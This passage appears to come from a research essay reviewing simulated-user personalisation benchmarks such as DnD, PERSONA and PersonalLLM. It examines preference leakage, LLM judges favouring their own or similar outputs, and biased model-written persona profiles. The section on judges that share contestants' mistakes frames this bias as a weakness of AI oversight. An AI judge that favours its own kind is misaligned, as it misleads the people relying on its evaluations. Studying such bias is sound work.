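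Thonet and colleagues checked the judge's scores and confirmed that it rated GPT-4o's freely written answers highest, GPT-4o's picks second and the untuned Llama model's answers lowest. One would expect this order if the scores reflect how well the answers fit. A bias toward GPT-4o's style could also explain why Llama came last, but not why the freely written answers beat the picks, since GPT-4o wrote both.

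The features may also favour FaRM, because they describe the candidates in much the same terms that GPT-4o used to make them different. At the tower, the party can approach carefully, talk or explore, and GPT-4o's features for DnD include caution, social interaction and exploration. For ELIP, GPT-4o had instructions to vary the complexity, length and tone of its answers, and the features it later named include technical jargon, precision and humorous tone. A person might choose an answer because it is true, or because its joke is funny. An ordinary reward model could learn that from enough examples, but FaRM could learn it only if one of its 20 features tracked it.

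In the generation experiments, a method can score higher simply by making Llama write more like GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, does this directly, because GPT-4o wrote all the picked actions it uses as examples. FaST is less likely to benefit this way, because it mostly trains Llama on the best of Llama's own attempts, as ranked by FaRM, and includes GPT-4o's text only as an extra candidate in the first round. On DnD, FaST raised the judge's score by 0.46 over the untuned model, compared with 0.27 for supervised fine-tuning. Imitating GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to explain FaST's lead.

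### When the judge taught the contestant

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps a model to have learned from its judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two "student" models, Mistral 7B and the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Both students started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that they would not already have picked up another model's habits. Finally, the three generators judged pairs of the students' answers to 1,305 questions from two standard benchmarks.

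The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose the GPT-4o student beats the Gemini student 60% of the time under the GPT-4o judge and 40% of the time under the Gemini judge. The average is 50%, and 60% exceeds it by 20% of its value. The score is the average of this excess over the two students.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
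|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% would result if each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student only 38%. A bias this large could easily reverse a ranking. In the last row, GPT-4o and Llama may both have judged fairly, or they may have similar tastes and lean the same way. We can't tell which from a score based on their disagreement.

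Leakage was much weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the teacher. It fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The pairing of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is probably closest to the 8.9% case.

Leakage also depended on how the students learned. It was 5.2% when the generators only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This suggests that a model's choices pass on less of its taste than its writing does, which is encouraging for datasets of simulated choices. In DnD, however, GPT-4o wrote the candidates as well as choosing among them.

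Judges did not need to recognise their students to favour them. When GPT-4o was asked whether a text came from its own student, it was right 41% of the time when it saw one text and 52% when it saw two, which is no better than guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three sets of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the texts did differ detectably depending on the teacher. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping their content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this cut the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of it seems to come from style. Leakage was also worse on subjective questions than on mathematics, and choosing an action for Grog is highly subjective.

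### Judges that share the contestant's mistakes

A judge from another company may still favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, deciding from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. The models also took the exam in multiple-choice form, which gave their real accuracy and showed which wrong answers they chose.

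Their measure of similarity has the same form as kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy. Two models therefore count as similar when they make the same mistakes, but not merely because they both answer easy questions correctly. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arose because better models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be lower for stronger judges.

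For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

These questions have right answers, so the study doesn't directly measure shared taste, but it does show why agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it seems. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which would make an independent judge harder to find.

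### How much judges favour themselves

The simplest kind of favouritism is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models and people. It is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers ought to prefer them. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted an independent "gold" judgement of quality from the score a judge gave its own answers.

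*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, coding and factual questions with known answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On mathematics, when the strongest judges preferred their own answer, it was correct 95% to 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

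A model that got a problem wrong may prefer its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and this would look like strong favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. It replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and found that the judge mostly preferred that one too. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond the control.

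The remainder was about 11% of the original effect on mathematics and code, 21% on following general instructions and 32% on questions about common misconceptions. Bias may therefore matter more where quality is harder to check, although other models supplied the "right" answers for the last two categories. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had an original rate of 54.1% and still favoured its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, but that result comes from only 20 questions.

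The cause of the remaining bias is unsettled. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributed self-preference to familiarity, because judges overrated text they found predictable, whether or not they had written it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found some self-preference when it compared outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. For the most predictable quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one.

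Self-preference in the strict sense has little effect on the ranking of methods in DnD, because GPT-4o-mini never judges its own text and every method personalises the same Llama model. The bigger concern is that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may prefer the same kinds of text.

A closer parallel to DnD is a benchmark that one model both writes and scores. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote each passage scored its translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Writing the test gave a model some advantage even when an independent program scored the translations, and the advantage grew when the model also scored them.

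In the same study, when the three models wrote and judged chatbot prompts in English or Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and modest for GPT-4.1. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to more varied writing, since models repeat themselves in characteristic ways when they write in a language they handle poorly. Selecting more varied passages also reduced the bias. DnD is in English and filters out near-duplicates, which should help. But the filter dropped over a third of the situations, which suggests that GPT-4o was repeating itself there too.

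### Why wrong picks can still give the right ranking

A defender of DnD can accept most of this and still argue that the dataset works as a benchmark. A benchmark only has to show which learning method is best, so the picks must be consistent enough to learn and equally fair to every method. Similarly, an exam with a few bad questions usually still ranks students well enough.

The earlier example of flipped picks showed random errors narrowing the gap between two methods without reversing it, and the same holds with three candidates. Suppose the simulated pick matches a real person's choice with probability a. When it doesn't match, it is equally likely to be either of the other two, whatever the methods predict. A method that predicts the person correctly with probability t will then match the simulated pick with probability

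a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t) / 2

This rises with t whenever a is above one third. Even if 40% of the picks were wrong, methods with true accuracies of 80% and 60% would score 52% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so detecting it takes roughly six times as many picks.

The calculation fails if a method tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller, as the rule of always picking the longer candidate did. Suppose GPT-4o picks between two candidates in each of 100 situations, and gets 20 wrong because it avoids rude actions. Method A predicts the person correctly in 60 of the 80 situations GPT-4o got right and 15 of the 20 it got wrong, for a total of 75. Method B also avoids rudeness, and predicts correctly in 66 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, for a total of 70. Scoring against GPT-4o's picks counts a wrong prediction in those 20 situations as right, so method A scores 60 + 5 = 65 and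 method B scores 66 + 16 = 82.

Methods that use GPT-4o or a closely related model are the most likely to behave like B. FaRM does this when GPT-4o names its features, but an ordinary reward model trained from Llama does not. The picks may therefore not be equally fair to both methods, though FaRM's lead could still be real.

Research on search engines offers a long-running test of the defence, because people and language models have labelled the same search results. Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) found a tau of 0.84 between human and model-made rankings of the top 60 of 75 systems, so the rankings disagreed on only about 8% of pairs.

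The rankings agreed less among the best systems. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) recounts that as the same researchers dropped more of the lower-ranked systems, tau fell from 0.89 for all 75 to 0.51 for the best 20, which means the rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Researchers most want to compare good methods, and a few very bad ones can make the overall agreement look better than it is.

The rankings were also less reliable when the judge had helped produce the results it scored. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) used a model-based evaluator to reorder each system's search results and then scored the systems with the same evaluator. After the reordering, human and model rankings disagreed on 18% of pairs of systems, more than twice the earlier share. In one comparison in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), people placed a group of reference rankers above every ranker based on a language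 model, while the model judges placed the group below them all.

Results for chatbots are just as mixed. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), three judges from different makers gave similar rankings and showed no sign of favouring their own model families. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. The median judge agreed only weakly with the human votes (kappa 0.22), but its ranking of the nine chatbots was fairly close to the human ranking (tau 0.67). That fits the defence, since many poor labels produced a fairly good ranking. But tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the judges, and someone without human votes wouldn't know whether their judge ranked well or badly.

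The best support for the defence comes from a personalisation method tested on both simulated and human users. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) first compared its method with simpler ones on simulated users, then asked people to choose among the results without knowing which method had produced them. The improvement carried over to the human users. The human test covered only food and images, but it shows that simulated users can identify the method people prefer.

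### Relabelling the picks

Researchers could test whether DnD gives a fair ranking of methods by having several unrelated models make the 1,290 picks again, using the same situations, characters and actions but putting the actions in random order. They would train every method on each new set of picks, test it on held-out picks from the same set, and see whether the ranking changes. Thonet and colleagues don't report such a test, though it would be quick for FaRM, which needs only seconds to learn new weights.

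GPT-4o should also redo its own picks, because rankings can change even when the labeller doesn't. In the generation experiments on DnD, DPO tied for eighth out of 15 approaches by average score but came 14th by Elo, a rating system from chess based on wins and losses against the other approaches. The characters, picks and judge were the same for both rankings. A change of labeller should worry us only if it moves the ranking more than GPT-4o's repeated picks do.

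Replacing only the picks would leave GPT-4o's candidates and feature names in place, so a fuller test would replace those too. For the generation experiments, it would also vary the judge separately from the labeller to show whether a method does better when the two are related. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a personalisation benchmark, did part of this by replacing its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6-sol. One of its two rankings changed little, and the other changed more. Both judges are OpenAI models, however, so this is a fairly weak test.

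*PerSPL* (2026) compares eight methods on two benchmarks with simulated users and two with real users. The benchmarks also differ in their questions and responses, so differences in a method's performance between them might not be due to the users. Relabelling avoids this problem by changing only who makes the choices.

If FaRM stayed ahead whichever model made the picks, its lead would not be specific to GPT-4o. Language models make similar mistakes, though, so the lead could still depend on tastes they share, and at least one set of picks should come from people. Thonet and colleagues say they will consider doing this with ELIP. Participants would make the picks for the 75 training and validation questions, then rate the personalised answers to the remaining 25.

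## PERSONA and its census-based profiles

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) built *PERSONA* to test methods for "pluralistic alignment", which means making language models serve people with different values instead of one average user. They first released the work in July 2024 and published it at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. *PERSONA* describes 1,586 user profiles, built to resemble the population of the United States, and 317,200 recorded preferences that go with them. One user is a retired manager who likes gardening, and another is a ten-year-old who likes drawing. Researchers could ask real people like these whether a model played them correctly, which they can't do for Grog, the half-orc barbarian played by GPT-4o.

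### From a census record to a profile

To build this population, Castricato and colleagues started with the Public Use Microdata Sample, which contains individual responses to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each row describes a real, unnamed person, so its combination of age, income and education exists in the country. Ordinary census tables aren't enough because they rarely show such combinations. One table might give the number of people over 70 and another the number earning more than $150,000, but few give the number of people in both groups.

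PERSONA sampled some attributes from this file and filled in other census-type attributes by procedures that the paper doesn't specify. GPT-4 then checked the profiles for contradictions, and the roughly 8.5% that failed were discarded. Next, PERSONA sampled a level for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using probabilities from a standard questionnaire. It drew quirks and mannerisms from a hand-compiled list. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts.

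The result has up to 33 attributes. Castricato and colleagues don't give a source for each one, but their description and the content of the census survey allow a fairly safe division:

| Attributes | Likely source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 attributes, including age, sex, race, education, occupation, income and household type | Census survey, with gaps filled by procedure | Data about real people |
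| Big Five traits | Random draws | Frequencies from a personality questionnaire |
| Quirks and mannerisms | Random draws | A hand-made list |
| Job description, free time, lifestyle, ideology, political views and religion | Mostly GPT-4 | What GPT-4 thinks fits the rest |

PERSONA's questions are mostly about controversial subjects, and the attributes that seem most relevant to them are in the last row. The American Community Survey has no questions on religion or politics. Castricato and colleagues found a strong correlation between their population and real census figures, but that comparison can't confirm attributes the census doesn't measure.

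PERSONA prints two complete profiles, which give an idea of how GPT-4 fills the gaps. The retired manager is a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a liberal and a Democrat. Her quirk is that she enjoys gardening, her lifestyle is "active and outdoorsy", and she spends her free time gardening or reading. The ten-year-old's quirk is that she prefers to express herself through drawing. Her lifestyle is "active and curious", and she spends her free time drawing or reading. Two profiles are weak evidence, but GPT-4 seems to have repeated each quirk as a hobby and added reading.

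As with the DnD characters, the check for contradictions may have made the profiles too typical. A profile with a very high income and no health insurance might be a mistake in the data, or it might describe someone who never bought any. Castricato and colleagues don't report which combinations GPT-4 rejected.

### Labels by assumption

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations and ratings. Castricato and colleagues took its 8,011 opening messages and dropped any that had no question mark or fewer than five words. GPT-4 then removed those it didn't classify as controversial, which left 3,868. The researchers matched questions to profiles at random, because people in PRISM chose their own topics and a model could learn to predict a user's opinions from the topic alone. The ten-year-old, whose profile describes her as too young to have political views, can therefore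 be paired with any question in the collection.

PERSONA makes its preference labels without a choice between answers, unlike DnD, where GPT-4o picked from a list. GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the profile, and this answer stands for what an average user would get. GPT-4 then reads the profile, criticises the answer from that person's point of view and rewrites it, and the dataset records the rewrite as preferred. If the gardener's question is about immigration, the only reason to think she prefers the rewrite is that GPT-4 wrote it to suit her profile.

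Castricato and colleagues did this 200 times per profile, using 150 questions from a pool of 3,000 and another 50 from the remaining 868. Of the first 150 pairs, 100 are for training and 50 for testing. The last 50 test whether a method works on questions from outside the training pool. The 1,586 profiles give 317,200 pairs in total, half of them for training. The public release, SynthLabsAI's *PERSONA* collection, is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It is smaller, with about 1,000 profiles and 200,000 pairs listed, again 200 per profile.

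To check the assumption behind the labels, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the users and choose between the two answers. It chose the rewrite 96% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the answers, so this figure mainly shows that it can recognise its own attempts to fit an answer to a profile. The figure also suggests that the rewrites did not ignore the profiles or become incoherent, because GPT-4 would probably have chosen them less often if they had. But no person matching any of the profiles took part, and GPT-4 would probably approve of a rewrite based on its own mistaken idea of what retired Filipino-American Democrats want.

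The percentage could also be high because the rewrites were simply better answers, as second drafts often are. One could test this by having the evaluator choose again with a different person's profile, or with none. If it still chose the rewrite 90% of the time, the profile would account for very little of the 96%. Castricato and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Another problem is that the prompts favor short answers. For every user, PERSONA tells GPT-4 in the critique prompt that "the demographic prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion. The rewrite prompt requires fewer tokens than the original and adds that GPT-4 is "a BAD CHATGPT" if it makes the answer longer. These instructions were presumably meant to stop the rewrites from growing, as they tend to when a model revises an answer to please a user. But they also mean that the preferred answer should be the shorter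 one in nearly every pair, so a method that always predicted the shorter answer could score close to 100% without using the profiles. This is the same systematic error as in the earlier example of a simulated user who always picks the longer candidate, but in the opposite direction.

The pairs also never show two users disagreeing about the same two answers, because each user's preferred answer was written for that user alone. A method can therefore do well by learning what the rewrites have in common, without learning what each user prefers. Pairing a user's own rewrite with one of similar length written for someone else would make this harder.

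### The case for an artificial population

Castricato and colleagues still have a good reason to simulate users. A personalisation method produces new answers that someone has to rate, and the people who took part in PRISM can't rate them all. Opinion polls cover many people but consist of multiple-choice questions, and a model that predicts someone's poll answers won't necessarily write responses that the person likes. A simulated population can judge any number of new responses, and two research groups can test their methods on the same users. Castricato and colleagues use GPT-4 as the evaluator partly because they want the judge to have the same preferences as the users in the data.

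This argument for PERSONA as a benchmark requires the judge to stay the same. An open model would therefore be more suitable as the judge, because anyone can keep a copy and run it for years, while companies change and retire the models they host.

In the benchmark, PERSONA Bench, a judge decides whether a response still needs revising to subtly suit the profile. Models that hadn't seen the profile passed about 5% of the time, regardless of their size. This low rate is reassuring, since a model shouldn't pass by luck or by writing well in general. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. Age is one of the best-grounded attributes in the dataset, so careful sampling from the census may affect the results less than expected.

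Castricato and colleagues also tested how much each attribute affects the choices. For every attribute, they made 40 small profiles with three other attributes each, then a copy of each profile with the attribute added. They used Cohen's kappa to compare the choices made for each profile and its copy on 20 questions, where a low kappa means that the added attribute changed many choices. No single attribute dominated. But the dataset's profiles have up to 33 attributes, so the experiment measures only what an attribute adds to a short profile. An attribute may add less to a full profile, where a person's politics, for example, may already be obvious from the rest.

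### Eighty people imitate twenty profiles

PERSONA's most interesting feature is its human check, which few datasets of this kind have. Castricato and colleagues chose 20 profiles with a fixed number of attributes, including core values and entertainment preferences. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed each profile to a different group of four.

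Participants had to imagine being the person described, choose the answer that person would prefer for each of ten questions, and explain why. Castricato and colleagues told them not to go by their own preferences, banned chatbots and promised a larger bonus for better reasoning. The researchers then took the majority answer of three participants for each profile, keeping a fourth in reserve in case they had to discard someone's answers. The comparison therefore rests on 200 majority answers.

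GPT-4 played the same 20 profiles, and its kappa with the human majority was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If every question had two answers, and GPT-4 and the majority both chose each answer about half the time, GPT-4 would have matched the majority on eight or nine questions out of ten. This agreement is much higher than GPT-4o's with the engineers in the simulated town, though the tasks are very different.

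The results for the other models are less clear. The COLING version gives no kappa range for them in the text, and its comparisons conflict:

| Model | Agreement with people, as the COLING version describes it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mostly 0.6–0.8, "high"; elsewhere lower than Llama 3 and Mistral Large, with a wide spread |
| Llama 3 70B | Higher than GPT-4; a figure caption lists it among both the best and the most scattered |
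| Mistral Large | Higher than GPT-4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Lower than Llama 3 and Mistral Large, with a wide spread |

It is therefore safer to conclude that several models can do the task than to rank them.

Using majority answers makes the agreement look a little better than using a single person's answers would. Suppose a profile has one natural reading and each participant finds it 80% of the time. The majority of three will find it about 90% of the time, so a model that always finds it will match the majority more often than it matches any one participant. Castricato and colleagues plot the agreement between participants, which is the realistic ceiling for GPT-4, but they don't discuss it.

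The larger limitation is that the participants were guessing too. A 25-year-old student playing the retired gardener has to guess what she would want, as GPT-4 does. If the two agree, they have read the description in the same way. That would be good evidence about an invented character like Grog, but retired gardeners are real, and the student may have the wrong idea about them. Both may even be wrong in the same way, since the model learned much of what it knows about gardeners from people who aren't gardeners.

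A direct test would recruit people who fit the description and let them choose for themselves. They would certainly disagree with each other, which would show how much a profile leaves open. If Castricato and colleagues had reported how often their participants chose the rewritten answer, those choices could also have tested the labels, as far as imitation allows. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not perfectly match real preferences, and that GPT-4 may be unusually good at playing Americans because its training data includes so much about them.

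### What models add when they fill in a profile

The census can't confirm what GPT-4 added to the profiles, but that wouldn't matter much if the additions were harmless. To test whether such additions are, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created four kinds of profile with increasing amounts of model-written detail. The first kind has only census data, such as age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model adds income, education and occupation from fixed lists. In the third, it also adds politics and leisure interests in its own words, a method taken from PERSONA. In the fourth, it writes a free description. The researchers used six open models to write roughly a million profiles, with 1,000 people per state for each kind.

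Li, Chen and colleagues then had models vote as these people in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The census-only profiles came closest to the real results. Each addition to the profiles moved the vote to the left, and when Llama 3.1 70B both wrote free descriptions and voted as the people described, the Democrats won every state in 2024. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the results were probably in the models' training data. It also appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another voted, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising its own writing. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

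The drift also appeared on questions unrelated to elections. As profiles gained more invented detail, the simulated public became more favorable to expensive, environmentally friendly cars and the liberal arts, and more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had asked real people these questions, so the answers can't show whether the shift was an error. Li, Chen and colleagues also ran 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of real American survey results, and found that agreement with real answers depended on the kind of profile, more on some topics than on others.

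The content of the profiles may explain why. A sentiment-scoring program rated the longer ones as more positive and more subjective. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. A population of contented, community-minded people would plausibly vote differently from the real one. This is only a correlation, though. To show that the invented detail makes the answers worse, one would have to add an equal amount of true detail to the same profiles and see whether the answers improved.

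In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the answers from 826 personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each set. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white, 85% agnostic and about 0.1% conservative. The questionnaires came from an earlier simulation of students, so no correct figure exists for most of these attributes. But from the same answers, GPT-4o made 26% of the people women and GPT-3.5 made 91% women, so at least one must be wrong. When the researchers raised the score for "psychoticism", a scale related to aggression and disregard for convention, the share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's output rose from 29% to 89%.

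PERSONA avoids the worst of this problem because race, sex and age were already in each profile before GPT-4 added politics, religion and lifestyle. Castricato and colleagues could replace these additions with values from a survey that covers the same topics, and check whether the users' preferences change. Li, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that PERSONA's filter removes impossible combinations but doesn't make the remaining ones match their real frequencies. Their criticism is slightly overstated for the attributes taken from individual census records, but it is true of everything added later.

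### Matching profiles to real populations

Newer collections use the same method on a larger scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* has six million profiles that follow official statistics, and a Korean version has a million. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the Korean version's mix of sex, age and province with official figures. Every group defined by these three attributes had a share within 1.81 percentage points of the official one, or within 0.56 when compared with the best-fitting census. Song and Hong call such a match necessary but not sufficient for valid answers.

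Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, then tested the answers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE played about 8,000 of these people and answered questions from a national survey about media use, such as whether they stream video. The models' estimates for 2024 were off by 17.0 and 13.8 points on average. Within groups of the same sex and age, the errors were 18.3 and 15.1 points, while assuming every group matched the national average gave an error of 11.6. The models had made their estimates worse by adding differences between groups. Gemini, for example, underestimated streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points. A young participant asked to imitate a 65-year-old might well make the same mistake, and a check like PERSONA's would count the shared error as agreement.

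Invented detail did not look harmful in this study. When the models knew only a person's sex and age, the errors rose to 22.3 and 22.1 points. Kim and Cho conclude that the model-written life stories add useful information, though they mention a study of Seoul residents that found the opposite. The shorter profiles also left out province, occupation and education, which come from official statistics, and some of the benefit may be due to those. A third version with all the official attributes and no story would have separated the two effects.

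True attributes do not always help either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) used data from American respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Across more than 70,000 answers, giving two open models several of the respondent's attributes did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but they got worse on a few questions and for underrepresented groups.

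One remedy is to start from what people have written about themselves. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a model summarise the posts of real users of blogs, Twitter and Reddit, telling it to cite evidence for what it wrote. After quality checks they had over 160,000 profiles. A model then played each person and took a personality test that a million real people had taken. Hu and colleagues kept the 70% of profiles whose simulated answers were most underrepresented relative to the human ones, and from these sampled a set whose answers came closest to the human distribution. The table gives the average distance from human results, where lower is better:

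| Profiles | The test used for matching | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.441 |
| Best existing public set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| From real posts, unmatched | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| From real posts, matched | 0.186 | 0.226 |

The matching helped a lot on the test it was designed for and only slightly on the others. Most of the improvement on new questionnaires came from using real posts, not from the matching. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the matched set still differed from real people. Their method also selects profiles by the answers a model gives when playing them, so it may favour a profile because its errors cancel the model's. That is fine for estimating totals, but PERSONA requires knowing what each user prefers.

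*Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, reverses PERSONA's order. A model first writes a life story in response to interview questions. A model then infers the person's likely age, income and other demographic traits from the story, and the platform selects stories to match a target population. The stories may be less stereotyped because they don't have to illustrate a census category, but they are still invented.

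Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, in *MPTA*, build their profiles from real survey respondents' answers instead of inventing them, so a profile can include beliefs and values that one person reported together. Longer contact with real people seems to improve accuracy further. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues predicted individuals' survey answers with 60.4% accuracy from demographics and 72.8% from interviews and earlier survey answers combined. The same people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Collecting interviews and survey answers costs money, which simulated users were supposed to save, but it also lets researchers hold back some of each person's answers to check the simulation.

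## How much simulated users and their options vary

PERSONA's users differ in age, work and politics, but one model wrote all the answers they are supposed to prefer. A model that strongly favours certain kinds of answer may choose much the same ones for many different profiles, which would leave a personalisation method little to learn. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by representing users as mixtures of reward models instead of profiles.

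### Users made from ten reward models

Zollo and colleagues took 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing datasets and collected responses to each from eight strong models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ten publicly available reward models scored every response. Reward models tend to score a helpful answer above a useless one, but Zollo and colleagues expected them to differ on which of eight good answers scored highest.

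To create a user, they draw ten random weights that add up to 1. The user's score for a response is a weighted sum, and the user picks the response with the highest score:

score = w₁ × reward₁ + w₂ × reward₂ + … + w₁₀ × reward₁₀

In an invented example with only two reward models, one scores short answers higher and the other scores detailed answers higher. User A weights the two models 0.8 and 0.2, and user B weights them 0.1 and 0.9.

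| Answer about dense bread | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Long | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The two users rank the answers in opposite orders. A user with equal weights would score them 3, 4 and 3 and pick the medium answer, which neither reward model ranks first. Mixing reward models can therefore produce new preferences. But if all ten reward models score one answer above another, every user does too, because the weights are never negative.

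Each user's ten weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares of a whole, whose parameter α controls how even the shares are. A large α gives every reward model about a tenth of the weight, so all users have nearly the same preferences, while a small α gives nearly all of a user's weight to one reward model. The squares of a user's weights add up to (α + 1) / (10α + 1) on average, where 1 means that a single reward model decides everything and 0.1 means that all ten count equally. Zollo and colleagues mostly used α = 0.05, which gives 0.70, so most of their 1,000 users have preferences close to those of one reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tests its method on PersonalLLM with α as low as 0.001, which gives 0.99, so the users' preferences are almost identical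 to those of individual reward models.

### How prompted profiles compared

For comparison, Zollo and colleagues took 1,000 profiles from PersonaHub, a large public collection, and had a reward model score the same responses for each profile. They concluded that the profiles produced preferences only half as diverse as the mixtures did. These were the measures:

| Measure | Mixtures | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
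| Prompts where one response wins over most users | About half | Close to 90% |
| Prompts where at least five of the eight responses are someone's favourite | About 60% | About 30% |
| Wins among the eight models that wrote the responses | Fairly spread out | Concentrated on four |

"Half" describes the middle row best. The gap is larger in the first row, where about 50% of prompts had no majority favourite among the mixtures, compared with roughly 10% among the profiles. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) likewise found that detailed profiles led to much the same preferences as featureless ones.

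The comparison is a little unfair to profiles. A reward model is trained to score responses, not to play a person, so the profiles may have had little effect on its scores. All 1,000 profiles also went through the same reward model, while the mixtures drew on ten. To separate the two effects, one could give the profiles to all ten reward models, or have a chatbot play them as GPT-4o played Grog. Until someone does, I take the result as a warning about letting one model choose for everybody, not as an estimate of how uniform PERSONA's users are.

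Dataset designers can also easily make simulated users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treated eight of PersonalLLM's reward models as users and compared their choices. At least one of the eight disagreed with the others on 87% of pairs, but 30% or more of them went against the majority on only 16%. Among five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, 30% or more went against the majority on 27% of pairs. In Personalized Soups, whose users were designed to have opposite wishes, this happened on 98% of pairs.

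One of the eight reward models agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It could reflect an unusual taste, or its higher scores could mean worse answers. PersonalLLM's ten reward models include a "cost" model, a type that normally gives higher scores to more harmful text. Unless Zollo and colleagues reversed its sign, simulated users whose choices depend on it would prefer more harmful answers, which would raise the measured diversity without representing anyone's taste.

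Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people, using survey questions from OpinionQA. They scored similarity as 1 minus the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the American population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But the measure seems to reward spread-out answers. When compared with white respondents, for example, the simulated users scored 0.832 and ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.817, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.699. The measure also compares only overall distributions, so it can't show that any one simulated user resembles a person.

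### Users that nobody can describe

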